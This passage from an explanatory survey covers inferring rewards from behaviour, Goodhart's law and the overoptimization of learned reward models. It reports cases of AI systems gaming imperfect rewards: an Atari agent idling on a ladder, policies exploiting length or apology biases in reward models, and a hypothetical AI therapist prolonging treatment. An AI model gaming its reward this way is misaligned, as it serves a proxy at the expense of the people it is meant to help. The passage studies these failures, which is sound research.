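$$\varepsilon_P = \frac{2}{\eta}\max\left\{\frac{2\hat\varepsilon}{\sigma},\; D^2 \sin^2\theta_{\max}\right\}.$$

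More data from the original environment can reduce the first term in the braces but not the second. Even a perfect fit therefore guarantees a small loss only under transition laws close to the observed one.

The second theorem applies to any reward in the analyst's class that fits the original environment, even one far from the true reward. If the environment used for a transfer test is similar enough to the original, all these rewards will recommend nearly the same policy there, so they will all pass. Any of them is then safe to use in the test environment, but the test can't show which are close to the true reward. To learn more about the reward, the analyst needs a test environment with a large angle to the original one, where wrong rewards would probably fail.

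Both theorems assume that the person acts optimally for an objective that includes a bonus for randomness, and that every state has some minimum chance of being visited. They give upper bounds for the worst case, so the actual loss may be much smaller. For the usual entropy bonus, the bounds can be enormous. Even in a problem as small as the one with two buttons, with rewards between −1 and 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a randomness weight of 1, two of the factors in the first theorem's bound multiply to about two trillion, and the remaining factors make the bound larger. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that these constants tend to be large and leave open whether smaller ones are possible. A large angle is therefore a good reason to prefer one test to another, but in realistic problems the formula can rarely be used to show that a reward is safe.

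They also ran a simulation to check whether the angle matters in practice. An agent moves around a grid of 36 cells, and a wind sometimes pushes it one cell further than it intended. They generated ten random rewards and, for each one, simulated one expert in a north wind and another in an east wind, with the chance of being pushed ranging from 1% to 100% across the experiments. They then inferred a reward using between a thousand and a million trajectories per expert, each 100 steps long, and optimized it in two new environments. One had a strong south wind. The other had no wind, and every control moved the agent in a different direction from before.

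Stronger winds made the two experts' environments more different, which increased the angle between them. As the theory predicts, the inferred reward was then closer to the true one and performed better in both new environments, especially the one with changed controls. More data also helped, but the method needed a lot of it for a problem with only 144 combinations of cell and action. When the angle was small, the experts' behavior left much of the reward undetermined, so the inferred reward depended heavily on the learning algorithm's random starting values.

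### When the behavior model is wrong

So far, we have assumed that the analyst knows how a person's reward leads to their behavior. With real people, the analyst has to guess. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend their results to people who are not quite optimal, but the extension adds an error that doesn't shrink with more data.

Skalse and Abate review several ways the standard models misdescribe people. Most assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, whereas psychologists have found that a benefit's value falls steeply over short delays and more slowly over long ones. Most also assume that people are indifferent to risk. An analyst can also be wrong about which options a person had. If the commuter doesn't know about a shortcut but the analyst thinks they do, the analyst will infer that the commuter dislikes it. Skalse and Abate cite 2020 work by Freedman and colleagues,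 which found that such mistakes are sometimes catastrophic. They also cite a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues, which found that wrong behavior models can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the models improve.

One might therefore try to learn the behavior model from the same data as the reward. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann studied this idea in 2018 and proved several impossibility results. To see the difficulty, suppose an analyst somehow knows what the commuter would do in every possible situation. Here are three explanations:

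- The commuter is perfectly rational, and values doing exactly what they do in each situation.
- The commuter is perfectly irrational and always picks the worst option. They value doing anything except what they actually do.
- The commuter has no preferences and acts purely from habit.

All three explanations fit everything the commuter would ever do, so no transfer test can rule any of them out. But a car would act very differently depending on which explanation's reward it optimized. Under the first, it would copy the commuter's habits, including mistakes. Under the second, it would avoid whatever the commuter would do, and under the third, it would have no reason to choose one action over another.

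None of these explanations is believable, but a preference for simple theories need not eliminate them, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed. Skalse and Abate summarize the result as saying that degenerate solutions like these are always available to an algorithm that looks for the simplest combination of a reward and a behavior model. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the commuter's behavior. The three above add only a short rule to that information, whereas an account of the commuter's real values and biases might need to add much more.

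Even given these results, we can infer what people want, and we do it constantly with the help of assumptions about which behavior is a mistake. For example, if the commuter swears after missing an exit, we assume they didn't mean to miss it. That assumption is reasonable but, as Christiano argued, we can't get it from accurate forecasts.

### Confusing means with ends

A more realistic mistake is to treat a means as an end, as in the earlier case of 99 days of boring work. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) begins with Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She might enjoy vegetables more, or she might prefer the taste of ice cream but choose vegetables for her health. An assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

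Marklund and colleagues show that an assistant that values Alice's means can cause the worst possible outcome, even though we might expect it to help her reach her ends. Their example has three states, which we can illustrate with a mountaineer. The mountaineer waits at home, with a reward of 0, for good weather, which comes with probability $\varepsilon$ each day. They then spend a day on an unpleasant climb, with a reward of −1, and a day at the summit, with a large reward $M$, before returning home to wait again. They can also stay at home or camp halfway up the mountain for as long as they like.

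Let $M = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 1/100$. A mountaineer who always moves on when possible spends an average of 100 days at home, one day on the climb and one day at the summit in each cycle. This earns $100 - 1 = 99$ over 102 days, or about 0.97 per day, which is the best the mountaineer can do. Suppose the inferred reward is right about home and the summit but gives the climb a reward of 5 instead of −1.

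| Policy | Inferred reward per day | True reward per day |
|---|---|---|
| Keep going to the summit | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Always stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Camp halfway forever | 5 | −1 |

An optimizer of the inferred reward camps halfway forever, which is the worst policy available. The inferred reward for the summit is still twenty times that for the climb, but the mountaineer can rarely reach the summit and can stay on the climb every day. Any reward above about 0.99 for the climb makes camping look best, and an error of 2 is enough to cause this on a scale where the summit is worth 100.

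Marklund and colleagues measure the confusion by treating the inferred reward as a mixture of the true reward and each state's long-run value, which includes everything the mountaineer can expect to gain from there. With these numbers, the climb has a long-run value about 97 higher than home, because the summit comes next, and the summit has one about 99 higher than home. If long-run value makes up more than about 2% of the mixture, the best policy under the inferred reward is to camp halfway.

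Their proof applies only to this example, and they say their definition of the mixture is probably too strict for real cases. But they identify two features that should make other environments vulnerable: the states that matter most are hard to revisit, and some intermediate state on the way to them is easy to revisit but unrewarding in itself. They suggest that therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder could have both features. Therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion briefly at first and then for longer. A cured patient leaves, so an AI therapist rewarded for short successes might keep producing them and never finish the treatment.

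The mistake can arise from a common method of learning rewards, in which people compare pairs of short sequences of events. The method usually assumes that people judge each sequence only by the rewards within it. But someone comparing a day that ends on the climb with a day that ends at home will probably also consider what comes next. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people do this, and they compare single steps from the same state, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals the long-run value, up to a constant.

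The learned reward then predicts these choices perfectly, so testing it on more comparisons of the same type would reveal no error. Yet optimizing it in the mountaineering example gives the worst possible result. For $\varepsilon = 1/100$, this happens whenever $M$ is above about 1.01.

A similar pattern appeared in a 2018 experiment, in which Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games using learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Marklund and colleagues report that the learned reward favored the top of the ladder and that the agent stayed there indefinitely.

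### Tests that separate means from ends

An analyst could test the two theories about Alice extensively without learning which is right. The analyst could offer her unfamiliar vegetables, change the prices, or watch what she orders on a trip abroad, but as long as vegetables remain the healthier choice, both theories will predict that she eats them. Now suppose Alice learns that one brand of ice cream is just as healthy as the vegetables. This is a tiny change, since her dinner options are otherwise the same, but the theories now make different predictions. If she eats vegetables for her health and prefers the taste of ice cream, she should switch.

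A cable car to the summit would likewise help distinguish the mountaineer's possible motives. Someone who loves climbing will mostly ignore it, while someone who only wants the view will take it. A much higher mountain without a cable car would be a more dramatic but less useful test, because climbing would still be the only way up.

An analyst can therefore judge a transfer test by identifying the most worrying wrong rewards and checking whether they would lead to different predictions in that test. The size of the change is a poor guide. For the reward that favored major roads, a single wide road beside a school may be a better test than another thousand miles of ordinary highway.

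Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues tested language models this way in *The Deep Value Benchmark* (2025). They showed each model a user's choices, in which a moral value always appeared with the same superficial feature. For example, the user might prefer options that avoided harm and used formal language over options that promoted justice and used informal language. A user who cares about avoiding harm would make these choices, but so would one who likes formal writing. The researchers then swapped the pairings and asked the model to predict whether the user would prefer an informal option that avoided harm or a formal one that promoted justice.

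Across nine models, predictions followed the moral value only 30% of the time on average. Every model scored below chance, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. A test that kept the original pairs together would not have revealed this, because a model that had learned only about formal language could have predicted the user's choices perfectly.

The user's choices supported both readings equally, so the models weren't ignoring any evidence, and the result shows which reading they tended to favor. In real records of people's choices, values and superficial features will usually favor different options some of the time, so models might do better with them. But the researchers knew exactly which features they had tied together and therefore which pairs to swap. An analyst studying the commuter has no such list, and can design a test to separate two motives only after suspecting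 that the commuter might have both.

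## Why can a small error in a reward grow under optimization?

Even good transfer tests leave some error in an inferred reward. The error may be small everywhere, or large but so rare that no test has revealed it. Because an optimizer tends to pick options whose reward is overestimated, the error for the option it picks can be much larger than the error for a typical option. How much larger, and whether the person ends up worse off, depends on how the errors are distributed and which options they affect.

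### Four forms of Goodhart's law

In 1975, writing about monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen, several of which can occur at once: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

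The regressional form is the simplest. Selecting options by an imperfect measure also selects for the measure's errors, as when the apparent best of the 16 commuting routes was overrated by three and a half minutes. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Tall people are better at basketball on average, but the tallest candidate probably isn't the best player. A modest transfer test can detect this problem because it shows how large the errors typically are. The analyst can then discount high scores accordingly.

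In the extremal form, the measure reaches extreme values only in situations unlike those where it was checked. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a wind gauge that may read too low once the wind exceeds the speeds it was built for. The error can also grow smoothly. Suppose the analyst leaves out a term of $-0.001d^2$, where $d$ is an option's distance from the tested ones on some scale. At a distance of 10, the error is 0.1, which is one minute of driving on the commuter's scale and easy to mistake for noise. At a distance of 100, it is 10, or 100 minutes. A test close to the original data will usually miss the missing term. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar problem in language models, where strong optimization leads to outputs that the reward's training data barely covered.

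In the causal form, acting on a correlation changes it. A planner might use a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, but enough windmills will slow the wind and make the model wrong. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example with learned rewards. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward may favor length, and optimizing it will produce longer answers that are no better. Held-out data can't reveal this, because nobody has lengthened an answer to see what happens. Opening a new road is a better test in this respect because it is a real intervention, but it helps only if the optimizer will change the same things on a similar scale.

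In the adversarial form, other agents with their own goals react to the measure. The usual example, which may not be historical, is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. A short trial of the bounty could have looked successful because breeding snakes takes time. Modest tests will generally miss such reactions if the other agents don't yet know about the measure or have little to gain from exploiting it.

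*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to an earlier version of this list, objects that the regressional form doesn't seem to be what Goodhart was talking about. The objection is reasonable, since regressional errors lead to disappointment but the measure may still be a good guide to which option to choose.

### Normally distributed errors

As before, write the inferred reward of an option as $\hat{R} = R + e$, where $R$ is its true value and $e$ is the error. Suppose $R$ and $e$ are independent and both follow normal distributions with a mean of zero. The expected true value of an option with a score of $m$ is then

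$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid \hat{R} = m] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(R)}{\mathrm{Var}(R) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}\, m.$$

If the two variances are equal, this is $m/2$. A high score is then due equally to quality and luck.

For example, if there are 10,000 options and both standard deviations are 1, the highest score will be about 5.4, and the option with that score will have a true value of about 2.7. That is only half its score, but still about 70% of the best available true value, which is about 3.9. Searching more options would raise the expected true value of the optimizer's choice further.

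In this case, the expected true value is half the score for both ordinary and extreme options, so an analyst who measures that ratio in local tests on ordinary options can safely extrapolate it to extreme ones.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that even here, the correlation between score and true value goes to zero among the very top options, though extremely slowly. These options have nearly identical scores, so the small differences in score barely help identify which is better, but all of them are still far better than average.

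Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this pattern benign. They also drop the assumption of independence. If the true value has variance $a$, the error has variance $b$ and their covariance is $c$, the expected true value of options scoring above a high threshold $m$ is approximately

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\, m.$$

Majka and El-Mhamdi assume $a$ is greater than $b$, which ensures the fraction is positive. Without that assumption, it can be negative. It is $-1/4$ when $a = 1$, $b = 4$ and $c = -1.5$, for example, so options with higher scores are worse on average. But the same fraction applies to ordinary options, so a modest test would show scores and true values moving in opposite directions.

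### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of large values falls more slowly than any exponential. Wealth has a heavy tail, but height doesn't. If two people have a combined height of 14 feet, they are probably both tall, but if they have a combined fortune of 10 billion dollars, one of them probably has nearly all of it. Similarly, if errors have a heavy tail and true values don't, an extremely high score almost always comes from an enormous error.

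El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied several cases in which true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and are independent of the errors. With exponentially distributed errors, which are on the borderline between light and heavy tails, the expected true value rises as the optimizer selects for higher scores, then levels off, at about 0.9 if the errors average 0.1. With power-law errors, which have heavy tails, the expected true value rises and then falls back to 0.5, the same as for an option picked at random.

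Suppose the chance that an error exceeds $x$ is $1/x^3$ for any $x$ above 1, and that one option has a true value of 1 while another has a true value of 0. To score above 2, the first needs an error above 1 and the second needs an error above 2, so the better option is eight times as likely to get there. To score above 11, they need errors above 10 and 11, and the better option is only 1.33 times as likely to get there. For a score above 101, the ratio is 1.03, so a score that high barely helps to distinguish them.

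A high overall correlation between score and true value offers little protection. For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that with a correlation of 0.9, an optimizer may do worse if it is more selective than the top 49% of options. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires 0.99995.

When the true values have the heavier tail, by contrast, the score remains an excellent guide however hard the system optimizes. Even when the errors have the heavier tail, the harm can begin only under very strong optimization. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, the overall correlation between score and true value is 0.99999, and further selection becomes counterproductive only at around the top one in four million options. A random sample of 100,000 options would probably include none of these.

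### Penalizing departures from the original policy

A common safeguard is to penalize the new policy for moving away from the original one, usually by subtracting from its reward a multiple of the KL divergence between the two. Developers do this in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a reward to people's judgments of a language model's answers and then trains the model to maximize it. They hope the reward is accurate for policies close to the original.

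Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that limiting a policy's divergence from the original policy can fail completely as a safeguard when errors in the inferred reward have a heavy tail. Some policies then achieve an arbitrarily high inferred reward with arbitrarily little divergence, but their true value is no better than the original policy's. These policies behave almost exactly as before, but very occasionally choose a plan whose inferred reward is far above its true value.

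When the chance of an error above $x$ is $1/x^3$, the inferred reward overrates one in a trillion of the original policy's plans by more than 10,000. Suppose a new policy picks such a plan one time in a thousand and otherwise behaves like the original. This raises the average inferred reward by more than 10. The new policy picks these plans a billion times as often, but the divergence is roughly the logarithm of that factor, about 20.7, times the one-in-a-thousand chance of picking them. That is about 0.02 nats, far below the 1.8 nats that choosing among 16 plans can produce. If the chance of an error above $x$ were $e^{-x}$ instead, raising the average error by 10 would require a divergence of at least 7.6 nats.

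The penalty works when the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues show that, in this case, the true value of the best policy rises without limit as the developer gradually weakens the penalty, provided that true values have no upper limit.

Kwa and colleagues' result for heavy tails shows that bad policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. With an ordinary penalty on divergence, they think the reward and the divergence will more likely both keep growing, and the true value may then grow too. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed level, where they expect the true value to end up near where it started.

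Kwa and colleagues also scored tens of thousands of sampled texts with two open reward models. The scores mostly appeared light-tailed, although one result was ambiguous. This is mildly reassuring about those models, but more than $10^{2000}$ texts were possible, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out extreme errors among the texts they didn't score.

### A rare error among 10,000 options

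Rare errors can cause trouble even when their size is fixed. Suppose the options' true values follow a standard normal distribution. The inferred reward is right for 999 options in 1,000 and 10 too high for the remaining one, whatever its true value. If an analyst checks 100 options at random, the probability that none is overrated is $0.999^{100} \approx 0.90$, so the inferred reward will probably appear perfect.

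An optimizer then picks the highest-scoring of 10,000 options. About ten are overrated and score around 10, while the best of the others scores only about 3.9, so the winner is almost certainly overrated. Because it is the best of about ten otherwise ordinary options, its true value is about 1.5, even though an option worth about 3.9 was available.

Now suppose the overrated options are also harmful. Each has a true value 5 lower than before, but the inferred reward gives it the same score. The analyst's check is just as likely to miss the problem, and the optimizer makes the same choice, which now has a true value of about −3.5, compared with about 0 for an option picked at random.

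| Options searched | Chance that any is overrated | Best true value available | Average true value of the choice | Average if overrated options are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 3.2 | 1.4 | −1.8 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.99% | 3.9 | 1.5 | −3.5 |

In both versions, searching 100 options gives better results than searching 10. An analyst who tried both search sizes might reasonably expect searching 1,000 to be better still.

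The errors never exceed 10 in the first version or 15 in the harmful one, so they technically have a light tail. In the limit, more search must help, because the optimizer still selects for true value among the overrated options. Searching ten million options would bring the true value back up to 3.9 if the overrated options aren't harmful, but if they are, it would take about two billion just to get back to zero. Results about infinite optimization can therefore be misleading about any particular amount of it.

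### When bad options are the overrated ones

The harmful version is so much worse because its errors depend on true value. When errors are independent of true value, a better option is always at least as likely as a worse one to get the highest score, no matter how heavy-tailed the errors are, so the optimizer's choice is at least as good, on average, as a random pick. Heavy tails alone can make optimization no better than picking at random, but the optimizer does worse than that only if the errors favor bad options.

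If errors in the inferred reward favor a bad option, even a tiny advantage in score can be enough to make an optimizer choose it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a text generator with three possible outputs, whose true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and whose inferred rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The generator produces the worst output only 2% of the time, so the inferred reward is a good guide to its ordinary behavior. But an optimizer always chooses the worst output because its inferred reward is 0.02 higher than the best output's, even though its acceptability is 0.5 lower.

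El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a much more extreme case. The errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value, so checking only the mean and variance would reveal no problem. But the error distribution has a heavier tail for worse options, and the expected true value of the selected options falls without limit as the score required for selection rises.

Light tails are not sufficient for safety either. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true values follow a standard normal distribution and the inferred reward is exact, except for options with true values between −1 and 1, which have normal errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. As the required score rises, nearly all the options that reach it come from this noisy group, and their true values approach 1, even though much better options exist. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but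 noisy options with true values near 1 dominate at very high scores because they require the smallest errors to reach them.) If the noisy options were instead those with true values between −3 and −2, the limit would be −2.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared light-tailed, yet *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that true reward declined under optimization. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence may explain the decline. Majka and El-Mhamdi found that dependence can reverse the usual effect of tail weight. In their example, large errors coincide with low true values, and the true value falls to its minimum faster when the errors have a lighter tail.

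An optimizer that influences people can create this kind of dependence by itself. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose preferences drift toward whatever they have already seen. The developers' test started with the user's correct original preference but underestimated how quickly it would drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, test scores correlated at 0.8 with true scores. The algorithm with the best test score had a true score of 986, while the highest true score available was 56,539.

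### Trading away what the reward leaves out

Limited resources are a more general reason why overrated options may be bad. In a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, a situation has several features, such as happiness and beauty, and improving one eventually requires giving up some of another. The proxy reward depends on only some of these features. An optimizer will eventually reduce every omitted feature to its lowest possible level, because keeping it any higher uses resources that could increase the proxy reward.

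In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth asks when optimizing a proxy is harmful. In his example, the true value is $x + y$, both features are at least 0, and resources limit them to $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. The proxy counts only $x$. Maximizing it leads to $x \approx 4.25$ and $y = 0$, for a true value of about 4.25. That is worse than starting with 3 of each feature, which has a true value of 6, but slightly better than starting with 2 of each, which has a true value of 4.

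Suppose the person starts with 3 of each, and the optimizer keeps $y$ fixed until spare resources run out. At first, $x$ rises to about 3.58 and the true value rises from 6 to 6.58. A test of this first stage would show the proxy and the true value increasing by the same amount. After that, $x$ can rise only if $y$ falls. When $x$ reaches 4, $y$ has fallen to 2 and the true value is back to 6. Raising $x$ by the last quarter of a unit then reduces $y$ from 2 to 0.

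Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell used a condition called compactness to argue that optimizing a proxy eventually does serious harm. Roughly, this means that nobody can trade one feature for another forever while staying within the resource limit and keeping the true value above some fixed level. Neth objects that their result guarantees harm only if some omitted feature can fall far enough. He also points out that compactness rules out any true value with a lower limit, although proxies can clearly fail in those cases too.

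He proposes two other conditions:

- **Minimal balance:** in every feasible situation with the highest possible true value, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Maximizing the proxy then can't achieve the best outcome.
- **Actual balance:** some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every feasible situation in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximizing the proxy will then eventually make things worse than doing nothing.

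Someone who starts with 3 of each feature satisfies actual balance, since the best they could do with no $y$ is 4.25, but someone who starts with 2 of each doesn't. Actual balance seems plausible for most things people care about. For example, a commuter who now drives fairly safely would probably not accept the least safe journey possible, however much time it saved.

Neth's results cover only the long run and don't show how soon the harm begins. They also assume a proxy that omits features, rather than one that includes every feature but gives some the wrong weight. The model therefore supports a warning about inferred rewards that leave out something important, but it doesn't show that every imperfect reward will do harm.

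### How general is the danger?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that harm is a plausible default outcome of continued optimization in general-purpose AI systems. Maier and colleagues start from the claim that no formal objective can fully capture what people want. They take the results on tails to show that the outcome depends mainly on whether the errors or the true values have the heavier tail. The tail of the errors can't be measured, because nobody can write down the true values. Maier and colleagues think the errors are unlikely to have the lighter tail, because they can grow along any of the many dimensions the objective leaves unconstrained. They conclude that developers should limit optimization because they can't determine in advance when it will become harmful.

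The theorems don't fully support the claim about the default. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs cover only specific families of distributions. They also say that avoiding the harmful regime requires errors with a lighter tail than the true values, but normal errors that are independent of true value are benign at any variance. Independent errors of any kind can't make an optimizer do worse than chance on average, so heavy tails alone aren't enough to produce the worst outcomes they describe.

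Their argument is stronger if it relies on what the objective omits. A system that can gain a little reward by giving up a lot of something unmeasured will do so, and its errors will then favor bad options. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. But when the agent's capabilities are limited enough, the model allows for proxies that improve on the present situation.

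*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that the mechanisms behind Goodhart's law don't make every proxy harmful, and that stronger optimization doesn't always reduce true value. The effect depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment. The paper recommends validating a proxy under the selection pressure it will face, which an ordinary transfer test doesn't do.

Maier and colleagues are more convincing about the breaking point than about the default. Someone who has tested only ordinary options usually can't tell whether trouble will begin when choosing the best of a thousand options or the best of four million. But knowledge from other sources can sometimes settle the question. For example, an app like Google Maps that can only recommend legal routes on ordinary roads is unlikely to do a driver much harm, however its errors are distributed.

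## What happens in experiments when learned rewards are optimized hard?

To find where optimizing a proxy reward starts to do harm, researchers need a true reward to compare the proxy with. In most experiments, they choose a reward to count as true, give the optimizer an imperfect version of it, and score the resulting policies on both rewards as the optimization gets stronger.

### Random rewards in small environments

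Karwowski and colleagues optimized proxy rewards with increasing strength in grids, branching trees and random networks of up to 512 states. For each environment, they drew two rewards at random and called one the true reward. They then mixed the two in different proportions to make ten proxies, some very close to the true reward and others almost unrelated to it.

Each reward was rescaled so that the worst possible policy earned 0 and the best earned 1. The drop was measured from the true reward's peak to its value at full optimization strength, so a run that peaked at 0.8 and finished at 0.5 had a drop of 0.3. The true reward dropped in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. In the rest, it was highest at full optimization strength, although it could still be well below 1.

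The 19.3% figure depends on the environments and proxies sampled. Rewards drawn at random have little in common with rewards inferred from people, so the figure doesn't estimate how often an inferred reward would fail. The drops were less severe when the agent gave most weight to near-term rewards, which suggests that long planning horizons increase the danger.

### Turning at a boundary

Their explanation is geometric. The occupancy measures of all possible policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, usually in many dimensions. A reward corresponds to a direction through this solid, and a policy earns more the further it lies in that direction. Once the analyst has removed any part of a reward that can't affect how policies rank, the angle between two rewards measures how much they disagree. If the angle is zero, they rank all policies the same way.

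Suppose a cleaning robot divides its time among the kitchen, the bathroom and standing idle. Its owner values time in the kitchen at 1, time in the bathroom at 2 and idle time at 0, but the proxy reward swaps the kitchen and bathroom values. The angle between the two rewards is 60°.

| Stage | Kitchen | Bathroom | Idle | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
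| Idle time runs out | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

At first, the robot raises the proxy reward fastest by spending its idle time on the kitchen, which also raises the true reward. When the idle time runs out, the robot has reached an edge of the polytope, which here is a triangle. It can then spend more time on the kitchen only by spending less on the bathroom, so the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls back to where it began.

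Karwowski and colleagues show that if the angle is below 90° and optimization starts inside the polytope, the first stretch always raises the true reward. The true reward can start to fall when the path meets a boundary and turns. After each turn, the path gains less proxy reward per unit of distance, so it points further from the proxy's direction and is more likely to point away from the true reward's direction too. As in Neth's example, a test of only the first stretch would miss this problem. This account assumes that the optimizer always follows the steepest route, which Karwowski and colleagues expect most training methods to do approximately.

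### Stopping before the turn

The same picture leads to a stopping rule. Let $\theta$ be an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The optimizer should stop as soon as

$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{next}}) - J(\pi)}{\lVert \eta_{\text{next}} - \eta \rVert} < g \sin\theta,$$

where $J$ is a policy's expected proxy reward, $\eta$ is its occupancy measure, and $g$ is the fastest rate at which the proxy reward can rise per unit of distance. For the robot, the rate is $g$ until the idle time runs out and $g/2$ afterwards. Since $\sin 60°$ is about 0.87, the rule stops the robot at the edge, where the true reward is highest. But an owner who believed that the angle was at most 25° would use a threshold of only $0.42g$ and let the robot abandon the bathroom.

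In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the stopping rule prevented every drop in true reward when it was given a correct limit on the angle. It also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any possible true reward within that limit would begin to fall, even though most would still be rising.

The analyst also has to know the angle $\theta$. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from the learning method and the amount of data, or from experts' judgments of the true reward. A transfer test doesn't provide it, because it checks forecasts of what one person does, while the angle depends on every policy available. The angle also changes with the transition law. The altered reward for driving onto the bridge had an angle of zero to the true reward until the city built the ramp. A limit that is correct in the test environment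 may therefore be wrong in a new one.

### Reward models for language models

Researchers have run larger versions of this experiment on the reward models used in RLHF, which learn from comparisons between pairs of answers. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores counted as the true reward. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for validation.

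They then optimized against each proxy, and the gold score rose at first and later fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, they found that the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d),$$

with separate constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for best-of-$n$ sampling and reinforcement learning (RL). Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the score rises and $\beta$ how strongly it bends back down. The first curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, so four times the divergence that gives the best policy wipes out the whole gain. With reinforcement learning, the decline is slower, and it takes about 7.4 times the divergence.

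The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The decline can therefore be predicted beyond the observed range. But the prediction required gold scores for policies that were already being optimized, and an analyst with only a transfer test doesn't have those scores.

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, and more data also helped. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A penalty on KL divergence had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. Because the gold score fell, Gao and colleagues rule out independent, normally distributed errors as the only cause. They mostly attribute the fall to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data.

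*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much more comparison data would help. They used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, up to 300,000 comparisons, and best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 8,192 answers. In their theoretical model, the gain in true reward over the original policy is at most

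$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true reward among answers, $K$ is the permitted divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the fraction of answers relevant to a given prompt. The data limit the gain because an answer that appears in no comparison is, as far as the optimizer can tell, only average.

If $p$ is 1, this limit is about 3.8 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and 5.2 with 300,000. Doubling the 3.8 limit would take about a trillion comparisons. The highest gold scores in their experiments also grew very slowly with more data, though for the smallest proxies, the square root of the logarithm doesn't clearly fit better than the logarithm itself. They haven't yet tested the formula with human preferences or by training a policy.

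### Newer rewards and longer training

Some recent reward models write out their reasoning before they judge an answer. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a policy trained against one of these models improved until step 320, both in its rating from that model and in its gold rating. Between steps 320 and 460, its rating from the reward model rose from 1,808 to 1,972, but its gold rating fell from 803 to 502. A policy trained with an off-the-shelf judge never had a gold rating above 542, but it had the higher gold rating at step 460. A comparison of the two judges at step 320 alone would therefore have favored the one that did worse later.

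*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a similar pattern for rewards based on rubrics, or lists of criteria for a good answer. On medical questions unlike those used in training, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then fell to about 28% while the proxy score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

Optimizers can exploit quite trivial flaws in a learned reward. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) traces one case of overoptimization to a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

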